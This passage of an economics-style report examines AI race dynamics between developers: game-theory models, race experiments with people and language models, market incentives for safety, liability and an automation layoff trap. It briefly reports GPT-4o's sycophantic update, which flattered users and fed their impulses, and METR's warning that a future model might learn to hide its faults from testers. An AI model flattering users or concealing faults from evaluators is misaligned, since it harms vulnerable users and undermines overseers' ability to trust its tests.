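This is a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint would more than triple every developer's payoff. The table also supports the second premise, that much of the benefit of restraint goes to others. If only one developer holds back, it loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, while each rival's payoff more than doubles.

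### Publishing every finding

If all the developers in Gan's model published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule without any limit on research. They would share a single frontier, so a developer that did extra research would advance its rivals as much as itself and gain no lead. It would also have to take all the extra danger into account. With three developers, one developer's extra research moves the common frontier a third as far, which adds a third of the hazard and saves a third of the time. The thirds cancel, so the developer compares *V* with *r*, as under the common rule.

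This works only if publication is complete and immediate. A developer that publishes three months late keeps a three-month lead, and one that keeps its best methods secret still has a reason to race. Gan also leaves out foreign developers, who could use the findings without publishing their own. Each developer would prefer its rivals to publish while it did not, so full publication would itself need a common rule.

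### Whether more developers make it worse

In Gan's main model, the *V* at which a developer accepts a month's delay is 5.0% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The research share also rises with the number of developers, from 11% to 50% and then to the 95% maximum. Each extra rival gives a developer one more company to take the prize from and reduces the share of the danger that each developer takes into account.

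In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the risk of catastrophe. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and the split moves some resources from safety to speed. They conclude that mergers can improve matters in some circumstances. In an interview with the public policy school UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda adds that when there are few firms, giving them more resources can also make them safer, because they then have enough for both safety and speed.

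But in Polborn's earlier model, from *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes each less reckless. In Gan's model, too, each developer may do less research as others join. If each new developer adds its own danger instead of taking a share of a fixed total, the incentive to pursue the prize is strongest with three developers and then weakens. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because there are more developers to cause an accident. The models' results are most alike for the step from one developer to two. A single developer has nobody to steal business from, and in Gan's model it would choose the same pace as the common rule.

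### How rivals respond to restraint

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues partly disagree with the argument's third premise, that rivals will not match a developer's restraint. According to UChicago Harris, they found that competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit itself to more safety and a slower pace. A firm that no longer expects its rival to rush has less to lose by being careful. An announcement that the company could quietly abandon would not have this effect.

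Without such a commitment, firms in their model may race even when they expect to lose by it. Suppose that building AGI carries a 50% chance of catastrophe, whether one firm builds it or two do. If there is a catastrophe, every firm loses 10. If there isn't, the first firm to build AGI gains 6. A firm building alone would expect to lose 2. But if its rival is building anyway, it expects to lose 5 by staying out and only 3.5 by joining with an even chance of winning. So it joins, even though both firms would be better off if neither built AGI. This is an assurance game, in which each firm does better by staying out if its rival does too, so a believable commitment could help.

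In Fudenberg and Koh's model, high risk can have the opposite effect and end racing. Two firms can change their speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, and danger arises only while the more capable firm is above it. A firm's profit grows at a rate of α for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's. A firm that advances only as fast as the threshold gives up 1 − *g* of extra speed. If its rival does the same, the firm loses (1 − *g*)(α − β) in profit growth, because the rival's slower progress does it less damage. If the rival keeps racing, the firm loses (1 − *g*)α.

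Fudenberg and Koh separate the low, middle and high risks described earlier by comparing the hazard of racing with these amounts. When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), a firm gains by racing even if its rival keeps to the safe pace. When it is above (1 − *g*)α, a leader gains by pausing for a while even if its rival never slows down. The middle range is (1 − *g*)β wide, so restraint depends on trust over a wider range of risks when a rival's progress does more harm to a firm's profits.

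Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, with one firm slightly ahead. The leader can slow down until its rival catches up. This is profitable if the rival then keeps to the safe pace too. If the leader expects the rival to race on, it never slows down, because it would earn about 1.5% less than by racing from the start. The two situations differ only in how the rival is expected to respond.

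The models' conclusions differ largely because their assumptions differ about how much danger one firm can remove. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader creates danger, so pausing removes the danger, at least until a rival overtakes the leader. In Gan's model, each developer causes a third of the danger and can remove only that third. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by others. Restraint by one developer should therefore do more good when that developer is clearly ahead than when several are close together, as the leading developers are in 2026.

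The rivals in Gan's model also respond less because each chooses one research share for the whole race and cannot adjust it later. When one developer slows slightly, each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be cautious. But with three or more developers, an extra month's lead also raises its chance of winning by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. Gan shows that with *N* developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a losing developer keeps, and speed up if it is less.

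With two developers this threshold is zero, so if one slows, the other always does too. With three it is 3, the value in Gan's main case, and with four it is 8. Among three developers, a winner would therefore have to be worth more than four times as much as a loser before rivals responded to one developer slowing slightly by slowing too. In November 2026 investors valued Anthropic at less than twice OpenAI's last reported valuation. Those valuations reflect each company's chances while the contest is unfinished, so the final gap could be much wider. But if the gap stays that narrow, Gan's condition implies that rivals would respond to Anthropic slowing slightly by speeding up a little.

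Firms also have to see a rival's restraint before they can match it. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between a firm's internal progress and the release that reveals it, during which the firm can race in secret. If the delay is six months and the safe pace is half the maximum speed, a firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In the middle range of risk, a long enough delay makes the safe pace impossible to sustain, so Fudenberg and Koh recommend outside evaluators who can see internal models. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists, firms that can immediately see when a rival stops will not race beyond a certain point. Each would stop there even if it believed that its rival's technology would stay at its current level, the belief that makes further progress look most profitable.

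Information about a rival can raise or lower risk, depending on what a developer learns. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a developer that overestimates its rival may spend too much on capability, so accurate information would lower the risk. A developer that learns it is far behind may give up, which also lowers the risk. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's game, a leader that learns its rival is close behind will cut back on safety to stay ahead.

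### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

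The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The three groups were playing quite different games. These are the expected points for a player who makes the same choice in every round of a race of average length:

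| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching a rival who sticks to one choice, so the race resembles an assurance game and participants had good reason to watch each other.

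Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. People facing a 90% maximum risk chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and how much risk people took in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. But people in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without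 controlling for players' first moves. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the relationship disappeared or reversed. The researchers looked for all these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

The experiment supports only part of the case about companies. It suggests that people answer a rival's risky move with one of their own, even when the risk to themselves is large. Company managers might do the same, but they have months to decide, advisers to consult and a business to lose. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show whether competition made anyone less safe than they would have been alone. It also does not test whether people neglect harm to others, because a player's risky choices endangered only that player.

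### Language models in the same race

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. A rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, but it barely predicted GPT-5-nano's choices.

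Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84% and 87%. More competitors did not consistently lead to riskier play. However, adding players also changed the payoffs, so these results do not isolate the effect of the number of players.

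It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round had changed the score only 22% of the time. They did not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison.

These results are weak evidence of how companies behave, since a language model has no shareholders, customers or staff. They are more relevant to companies that let AI systems make competitive decisions. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks, the models they tested chose Unsafe between 50 and 98 percentage points more often. A company that delegated such a decision could get a reckless or a careful answer depending on how it described itself.

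## When safety costs a developer sales and when it wins them

In most models of an AI race, safety only slows a developer down. The developer gives up money, computing power, time or product quality to make an AI system safer. But some safety work brings in customers, because a system that invents fewer facts or leaks fewer secrets is a better product. Whether competition helps or hurts safety therefore depends largely on whether the people who would be harmed are also the people paying for the system.

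Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers who each pay $100,000 a year, and it is considering two safeguards. One would reduce false answers and save its customers $40 million a year. The other would make the model harder to use for fraud and save strangers $40 million a year. Customers would pay only for the first safeguard, and courts make the developer pay for a tenth of the fraud losses.

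| | Fewer false answers | Less fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | $20 million | $20 million |
| Harm prevented | $40 million, to customers | $40 million, to strangers |
| Extra revenue | Up to $40 million | None |
| Damages avoided | None | $4 million |
| Effect on profit | Up to $20 million gained | $16 million lost |

Each safeguard prevents twice as much harm as it costs, but only the one against false answers pays for itself. Competition makes that safeguard more profitable, because a developer that tolerates false answers will lose customers to rivals that don't. Competition can also make the fraud filter more expensive. If the filter also blocks some legitimate requests and 5% of customers leave, the developer loses another $5 million. Those customers would have no reason to leave if every rival had to use the same filter.

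Markets can also undersupply reliability if customers can't recognise it. If the customers who can recognise it receive only a quarter of the safeguard's benefit, the developer can charge at most $10 million more, and the safeguard loses money.

Security helps a developer win sales, as reliability does, because a bank will pay for a model that does not leak its account data. Protection from liability also helps, because a hospital that patients can sue will pay for a model that makes fewer medical errors, even though the patients are not the developer's customers.

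### Safety in a supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the kind of safety that adopters pay for. One developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. The model lowers the firms' costs, but its mistakes damage their reputations or bring fines. The developer first pays for safety training that benefits all the firms. Each firm then negotiates a fee, pays for further training that helps only itself, and decides how much to sell.

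Tsoy compares the result with two benchmarks. One is the spending that would maximise the combined profits of the developer and the firms. The other is market welfare, which adds the value consumers get from the firms' products but leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers.

The firms spend more than would maximise combined profits. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes bookings from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. This is business stealing, but here it leads to more safety. Tsoy's formulas give an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that doubling the safety training halves the cost of mistakes, and that the firms' products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). The amount of safety training behind each firm's product then compares with the benchmarks as follows:

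| Competing firms | Against the combined-profit benchmark | Against the market-welfare benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% more | 6% less |
| 5 | 91% more | 9% more |

But more competitors do not make the products safer. Going from two firms to five cuts the training behind each product by about 20%, because each firm sells less and so gains less from lower costs. The five firms exceed the benchmarks by a wider margin only because the benchmarks fall even more.

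The developer may spend too little on safety work because bargaining gives it only part of the value that work creates. Suppose it gets half the gain from each deal, and its training carries over only partly to the firms' own tasks. If it charges a flat subscription, it does about a quarter of the training that would maximise combined profits. If it charges by use, as Anthropic mostly does, and has five customers, it does about an eighth. The firms would gain as a group by paying the developer to do more, but each negotiates its own fee after the developer has chosen its spending.

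If regulators set a minimum safety standard for the finished products that is higher than the firms would choose, the products become safer, and the developer may do more of the safety training. If regulators instead set a minimum for the developer's own model, the firms respond by cutting their own safety training. The products become safer only once the developer does more training than the firms wanted in total. The rule still saves money, because the developer trains once for everyone. If either standard is too strict, firms may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market.

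Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business. When Tsoy briefly extends the model to several developers, competition between them lowers their fees but does not change safety spending, as long as switching is costly. The model therefore gives reason to expect competing firms to pay for safety when mistakes cost them money, but it does not cover the AI harms that worry people most.

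### Releasing early to keep customers

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when two developers release their products, leaving out safety spending. Each developer can release in the first of two periods and learn from experience whether its product is safe, or test privately and release in the second period if the test finds no danger. A developer that releases an unsafe product pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product after one period. A developer that releases before its rival, and whose product is safe, keeps more than half the market when the rival arrives.

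Suppose a safe product earns $1 billion per period, which the developers split if both sell it early or both wait. Releasing an unsafe one costs $1 billion in damages, which they also split if both release. The products are similar enough that both are safe (a 45% chance) or both are unsafe (55%). Private tests always detect the danger, and a developer that releases first keeps 80% of the market. Their expected profits, in millions of dollars, are:

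| | B tests first | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | 225, 225 | 90, 260 |
| **A releases early** | 260, 90 | 175, 175 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers release early, although each would earn $50 million more if both tested first. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If the early developer kept only 65% of the market, it would earn about $193 million by releasing alone, less than the $225 million it would earn if both tested first. The situation would then be an assurance game, though both might still release early for fear that the other would.

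Competition can also delay a useful release. When private tests are poor and the developers' products are similar, releasing one is the best way to learn whether they are safe, so each developer may wait for the other to take that risk.

Tsoy is more optimistic about competition, mainly because the firms in that paper win customers by being safer, while the developers in Choi and colleagues' model win them by releasing earlier. A real developer can win customers either way, and extra testing may improve its product but let a competitor get ahead.

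### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful developer can start a "race to the top" by showing that a safeguard is practical. Once customers, employees or regulators come to expect the safeguard, rivals have to adopt it, and the first developer must improve something else to stand out.

The best evidence for this is that rivals have copied Anthropic. In 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, which states the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within eight months. In September 2026, soon after Amodei promised to open Anthropic's work to outside evaluators, OpenAI said it would let outside groups test its models during training as well as before launch (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). OpenAI may have been responding to its own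 employees or to the public debate about slowing down. It also named no partner and set no terms of access, so its promise was easier to make than Amodei's.

Anthropic is itself under commercial pressure. In a resignation letter quoted by Choi and colleagues, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". We can't tell from one employee's account how often the company gave in, but a race to the top depends on the leader resisting those pressures for years.

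### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and it went with the users' judgement.

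Other users complained almost immediately, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. It promised to block future launches over problems like this, even when user trials looked good. This supports the view that customers can make a developer safer. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, but that example had not been enough to make OpenAI safer.

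Customers rejected only the most obvious flattery. Altman acknowledged that the version OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). It is unclear from these cases how many of the crises the chatbot caused. But they suggest that buyers may fail to demand protection even for themselves, because someone who is losing touch with reality may value a chatbot that agrees with them.

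OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, flattered users less and challenged delusions. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". One of the company's goals was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI responded to the lost appeal by letting users choose a friendlier personality.

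A developer could reduce this conflict by measuring success differently. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in user feedback. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a problem across the industry and that fully fixing it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Customers who left over flattery might therefore have found much the same behaviour in competitors' models.

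### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Its sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*).

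Later testing periods were longer than a few days but still far short of six months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had three weeks for GPT-5 in August 2025 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, assessed GPT-5.5 in eight days in April 2026. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists these periods. They do not show a steady decline, because the two groups look for different dangers. Developers also release models more often than they did in 2023, so each release may contain less that is new. But competition gives developers a reason to shorten the tests even when the danger has not fallen.

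Anthropic's accounts suggest how strong that reason is. In the middle case calculated earlier, a three-month delay costs $4.4 billion in revenue, or about $340 million a week. A shorter delay would probably cost less per week, since fewer customers would switch. Even so, the lost sales would probably far exceed the testers' wages.

Longer tests would not catch everything. After examining OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that a future model that shows far fewer faults might have learned to hide them. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to rule this out, so ordinary tests before release are not enough.

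A law could remove the advantage of cutting tests short by making every developer wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers register each new version of a model with an auditor, then use it only for safety testing for at least 10 days. That minimum might later rise to 90 days. The wait would apply even to use inside the company, where a new model could otherwise speed up work on the next one.

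### What buyers can see

Buyers can already compare models on some kinds of reliability. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

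If two models each fail to answer 400 questions correctly, one with a 59% rate gives 236 false answers and one with a 4% rate gives 16. The models ran at different effort settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Competition evidently has not forced developers to the same level of reliability. Buyers may care more about other abilities, or check the answers themselves, as programmers do when they run a model's code. Guessing also has a commercial benefit, because some guesses are right. Claude's high rate counts against the idea of a race to the top, because the developer best known for safety did much worse than Google on a fault that directly affects customers.

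A customer can count a model's false answers but cannot easily find out whether it helps criminals or how its developer uses it before release. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say developers have often not deployed their internal safeguards. Buyers have little commercial reason to investigate this, and developers have little to gain from fixing a problem buyers cannot see.

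Outside evaluators could tell customers how safe a model is. Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with them, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science behind the tests and the evaluators' independence. A good result is also only limited evidence of safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a model may be unreliable in other settings even if its tests found no failures.

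### What liability and insurance would change

Liability can make a developer consider harms that its customers ignore. In the fraud example, the filter becomes profitable once courts make the developer pay for more than half of the losses, assuming no customers leave.

Making a developer pay for all the harm can be too much if others receive much of the benefit. In Choi and colleagues' model, a monopolist makes the socially best decision about when to release if its liability is

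*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*)

where *D* is the total harm from an unsafe product and *C* is the benefit to consumers for each dollar of the developer's profit. If consumers gain as much as the developer, it should pay for half the harm.

This does not stop two developers from racing. In the example with early releases, the right liability is $1 billion if the total harm is $2 billion and consumers gain as much as the developers do, yet both developers still release early. By the model's formulas, liability would have to rise to about $1.31 billion before testing first was each developer's better choice whatever its rival did.

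It may matter less whether the developer or the adopter pays for accidents. Tsoy finds that splitting an existing liability between them doesn't change safety, because the developer recovers its share through higher fees. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes AI less profitable, which can reduce safety spending.

Lawsuits may already be affecting OpenAI. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, which then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It later added alerts for parents, though bad publicity gave it another reason to act. Victims of AI-assisted fraud have a harder time suing because they usually can't tell which model the criminal used.

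Insurance could turn the risk of a rare but enormous court award into a yearly premium. To cover a 1% annual chance of a $10 billion award, an insurer would have to charge at least $100 million a year. If another month of testing halved that chance, the developer might save $50 million a year in premiums, but the delay could cost it more than $1 billion in sales. With these figures, insurance would encourage cheap safeguards but do little to encourage longer testing.

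Insurers would also struggle to set prices without a long record of past claims. If leading models share the same faults, many claims could arrive at once, so insurers would probably limit their cover. A developer also can't lose more than it is worth, so a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose at most that much from a disaster that cost the world $10 trillion.

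## Why firms automate when their rivals do

Most adopters compete on price, quality and speed in ordinary markets and have no stake in who builds the most capable model. AI matters to them mainly because it can do some of their work more cheaply. An adopter that keeps people in that work gives up the saving, which hurts it more if its rivals automate.

### Ordinary competition

Suppose ten agencies sell translations for $20 a page. A page costs $18 to produce, mostly in translators' pay, which leaves $2 of profit. One agency then uses AI to cut its cost to $12. It can keep the old price and earn $8 a page, or undercut the others and take their customers. The others copy it, and competition pushes the price down to $14 a page, which leaves $2 of profit again. An agency that still uses only human translators loses $4 on every page if it matches that price.

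The profit from adopting early is temporary, but a firm that refuses to adopt faces a lasting loss. The agency that refuses can survive if enough customers will pay $20 for a human translation, as a publisher might for a novel. Otherwise it has to adopt AI or close.

Customers save $6 a page, and some can now buy translations they could not afford before. Agencies lose sales because customers found a better deal, and translators lose pay and may deserve help. These losses alone are not a market failure, which economists define as firms' choices wasting something that a different arrangement would have saved. There would be a market failure if the AI translations also did harm that neither the agencies nor their customers paid for, such as injuring a patient who followed a mistranslated leaflet.

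Firms may replace people gradually or all at once. In the *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) model, firms that mix people and machines can gradually reduce the human share as AI improves. But if every firm is either all-human or all-machine, a small improvement in AI can make the all-machine firms cheaper and drive the all-human ones out of the industry. A firm in such an industry that doesn't automate may do well until shortly before it fails.

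### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a case in which automation also hurts the firms that automate. Workers are also customers, so if they lose their jobs and cannot find others that pay as well, they spend less and every firm in the industry loses sales. The firm that laid them off keeps the whole cost saving but bears only part of the lost sales.

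In the model, each of *N* identical firms has one worker per task and decides what share of its tasks to automate. The example below uses the paper's illustrative values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of firms | 7 |
| *w* | Wage per task | 1 |
| *c* | Cost of AI per task | 0.3 |
| *s* = *w* − *c* | Saving per automated task | 0.7 |
| λ (lambda) | Share of their pay that workers spend on the industry's product | 0.5 |
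| η (eta) | Share of lost pay that laid-off workers recover, from new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* | Spending the industry loses per automated task | 0.35 |
| *k* | Friction, or how quickly further tasks become harder to automate | 1 |

If a firm automates a share *a* of its tasks and the industry average is *A*, its profit per original worker, compared with no automation anywhere, is

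*s* × *a* − ℓ × *A* − (*k*/2) × *a*²

When one firm automates a little more, the industry average rises by only 1/*N* as much, so the firm counts a demand loss of ℓ/*N*, or 0.05, instead of the full ℓ, or 0.35. It keeps automating until the friction on the next task equals the saving minus this smaller loss, at *a* = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*, or 65%. If the seven firms chose a single rate to maximise their joint profit, they would count the full loss and stop at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*, or 35%.

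The formula gives these profits for a single firm, in multiples of the wage:

| | Six rivals automate 35% | Six rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm automates 35%** | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| **Firm automates 65%** | 0.106 | 0.016 |

Automating 65% earns the firm 0.045 more whatever its rivals do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the wage is $50,000, each firm makes about $800 in extra profit per original worker instead of about $3,100. A firm that holds back alone does worse than if nobody had automated, because it loses sales as a result of its rivals' layoffs and misses much of the saving from automation.

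The gap widens with more competitors. A monopolist would automate 35%, because it bears all of the lost demand. Two firms would each automate 52.5%, and a very large number would automate 70%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more per task than a worker does. Each firm then automates further, hoping to take sales from the others, but no firm's share grows because they all do it. The same kind of business stealing drives developers to race.

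### Why the firms cannot talk their way out

All seven firms in the model know exactly what is happening, and all would gain if every firm stopped automating at 35%. But they face a prisoner's dilemma, so each would break a promise to stop there even if it trusted the others to keep theirs.

An enforceable contract would help only if every firm signed it. If six firms sign and choose the automation rate that maximises their combined profit, they automate 40% and earn 0.048 each. The firm that stays out automates 65% and earns 0.091, more than the 0.061 it would earn by joining. By the model's formulas, if firms were free to leave, no group larger than three would last. A group of three would lower the industry's average automation rate only from 65% to 61%.

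Bargaining with workers does not solve the problem either. A firm's employees can demand severance pay, which makes automation more expensive, but much of the damage from automation falls on rival firms, which take no part in those negotiations.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give two more reasons to doubt private agreements. Firms cannot verify how much their rivals have automated, and because automation is hard to reverse, punishing a firm later for breaking an agreement does not undo the damage. The first reason seems weaker, since large layoffs are usually public. The paper itself cites the payments company Block, which announced in February 2026 that it was cutting nearly half of its 10,000 staff.

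### Why a tax works in the model

A tax on each automated task can close the gap because it changes the decision to automate one more task. The right rate is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), the part of the lost demand that a firm imposes on its rivals. In the example, the tax is 0.30. With the 0.05 that the firm already bears, it now pays the full 0.35 cost of lost demand and stops automating at 35%.

Other policies leave a gap between what firms do and what would maximise their joint profit:

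| Policy | Firms automate | Joint profit is highest at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Laid-off workers recover 65% of their pay | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not a firm automates, so it raises spending without changing any firm's decision. A tax on profits takes the same percentage of every possible profit, so it doesn't change which rate of automation is most profitable. Profit-sharing returns some money to people who will spend it in the industry, but most of that spending goes to other firms. Retraining narrows the gap by making layoffs less harmful, and firms then automate slightly more.

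Firms would probably oppose the tax unless they got the money back. If the government kept the revenue, the tax would cut each firm's profit from 0.016 to −0.044. If it returned the revenue in equal shares, each firm would earn the full 0.061.

Suppose the government instead passes the tax on each task to the worker who used to do it. Laid-off workers then spend more, so the tax can be lower. With the example's numbers, the tax settles at 0.21, workers recover 51% of their pay, and firms automate about 46% of tasks. A law requiring firms to pay the same 0.21 as severance would have the same effect. Any compulsory charge on each automated task can therefore work, so the conclusion that only a tax works is too narrow.

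A real tax would be harder to run because officials would have to decide what counts as an automated task when AI does half of someone's job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and purchases of AI to measure automation. They also warn that a country that adopted the tax alone could push work abroad.

### What the result depends on

The example assumes that workers spend half their pay on their own industry's product, which is far too high for a single industry. If call-centre workers spend 1% of their pay with the companies that employ them, those companies automate 69.9% of tasks when 69.3% would maximise their joint profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one industry understates the harm, because layoffs reduce spending everywhere. The total loss of demand may be large, but it falls mostly on other industries, so even a perfect agreement among call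 centres to limit automation would hardly reduce it.

Lower prices are a bigger problem for the model. Its firms always sell everything they produce, so when workers spend less, the price falls and customers get the same goods for less money. Going from 35% to 65% automation saves customers 0.105 per unit, more than twice the 0.045 that firms lose in profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave this saving out of their totals, though they concede that their measure understates consumers' gains when AI raises output. If we include the saving, firms and customers together do best at 70% automation, and the firms no longer appear to automate too much.

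Workers' pay still falls by 0.21 per original worker between the two rates, while firms and customers together gain 0.06. The case for restraint then depends on the pay that laid-off workers never recover. Competition is less central to that case, since a monopolist would also ignore much of this loss.

Cheaper products may also sell in greater numbers, which the model rules out by fixing how much people spend. If customers ordered twice as many translated pages when the price fell from $20 to $14, the agencies' combined revenue would rise by 40%. If AI also did half the work on each page, the agencies would need as many translators as before.

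Better-paid new jobs can reverse this result. If laid-off workers move to jobs that pay the same, firms automate 70%, which also maximizes their joint profit. If the new jobs pay 20% more, each layoff adds to demand. Firms then automate about 71%, when 80% would maximize their joint profit, and the right policy is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this case is unlikely, because workers in past mass layoffs suffered large, lasting pay losses.

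Displaced workers may find it harder to get new jobs as automation spreads, either because more people compete for the remaining jobs or because workers at automating firms lose their skills. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) finds that when firms are alike, the model's automation rates and tax are the same whichever of these is the cause.

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spend half there, the automation rate falls only from 65% to 61%, because most of that money goes to rival firms. Across a whole economy, however, owners buy many other things and invest much of the rest, and investment, such as building a data centre, also creates demand. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, an essay in the newsletter Economic Forces, argues that basic economics rules out a widely read Citrini Research scenario in which AI layoffs cause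 demand to collapse. Firms could still automate somewhat too much without such a collapse.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, traces where income goes in a model economy in which wages adjust and households save. In an adverse scenario, automation makes it harder for people to move into skilled work, makes older equipment obsolete and enriches only a few owners. Consumption ends up lower than it would without automation. It ends up higher if productivity gains are larger, disruption is smaller and ownership is wider. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between these two outcomes, but chose several of the most important inputs instead of estimating them.

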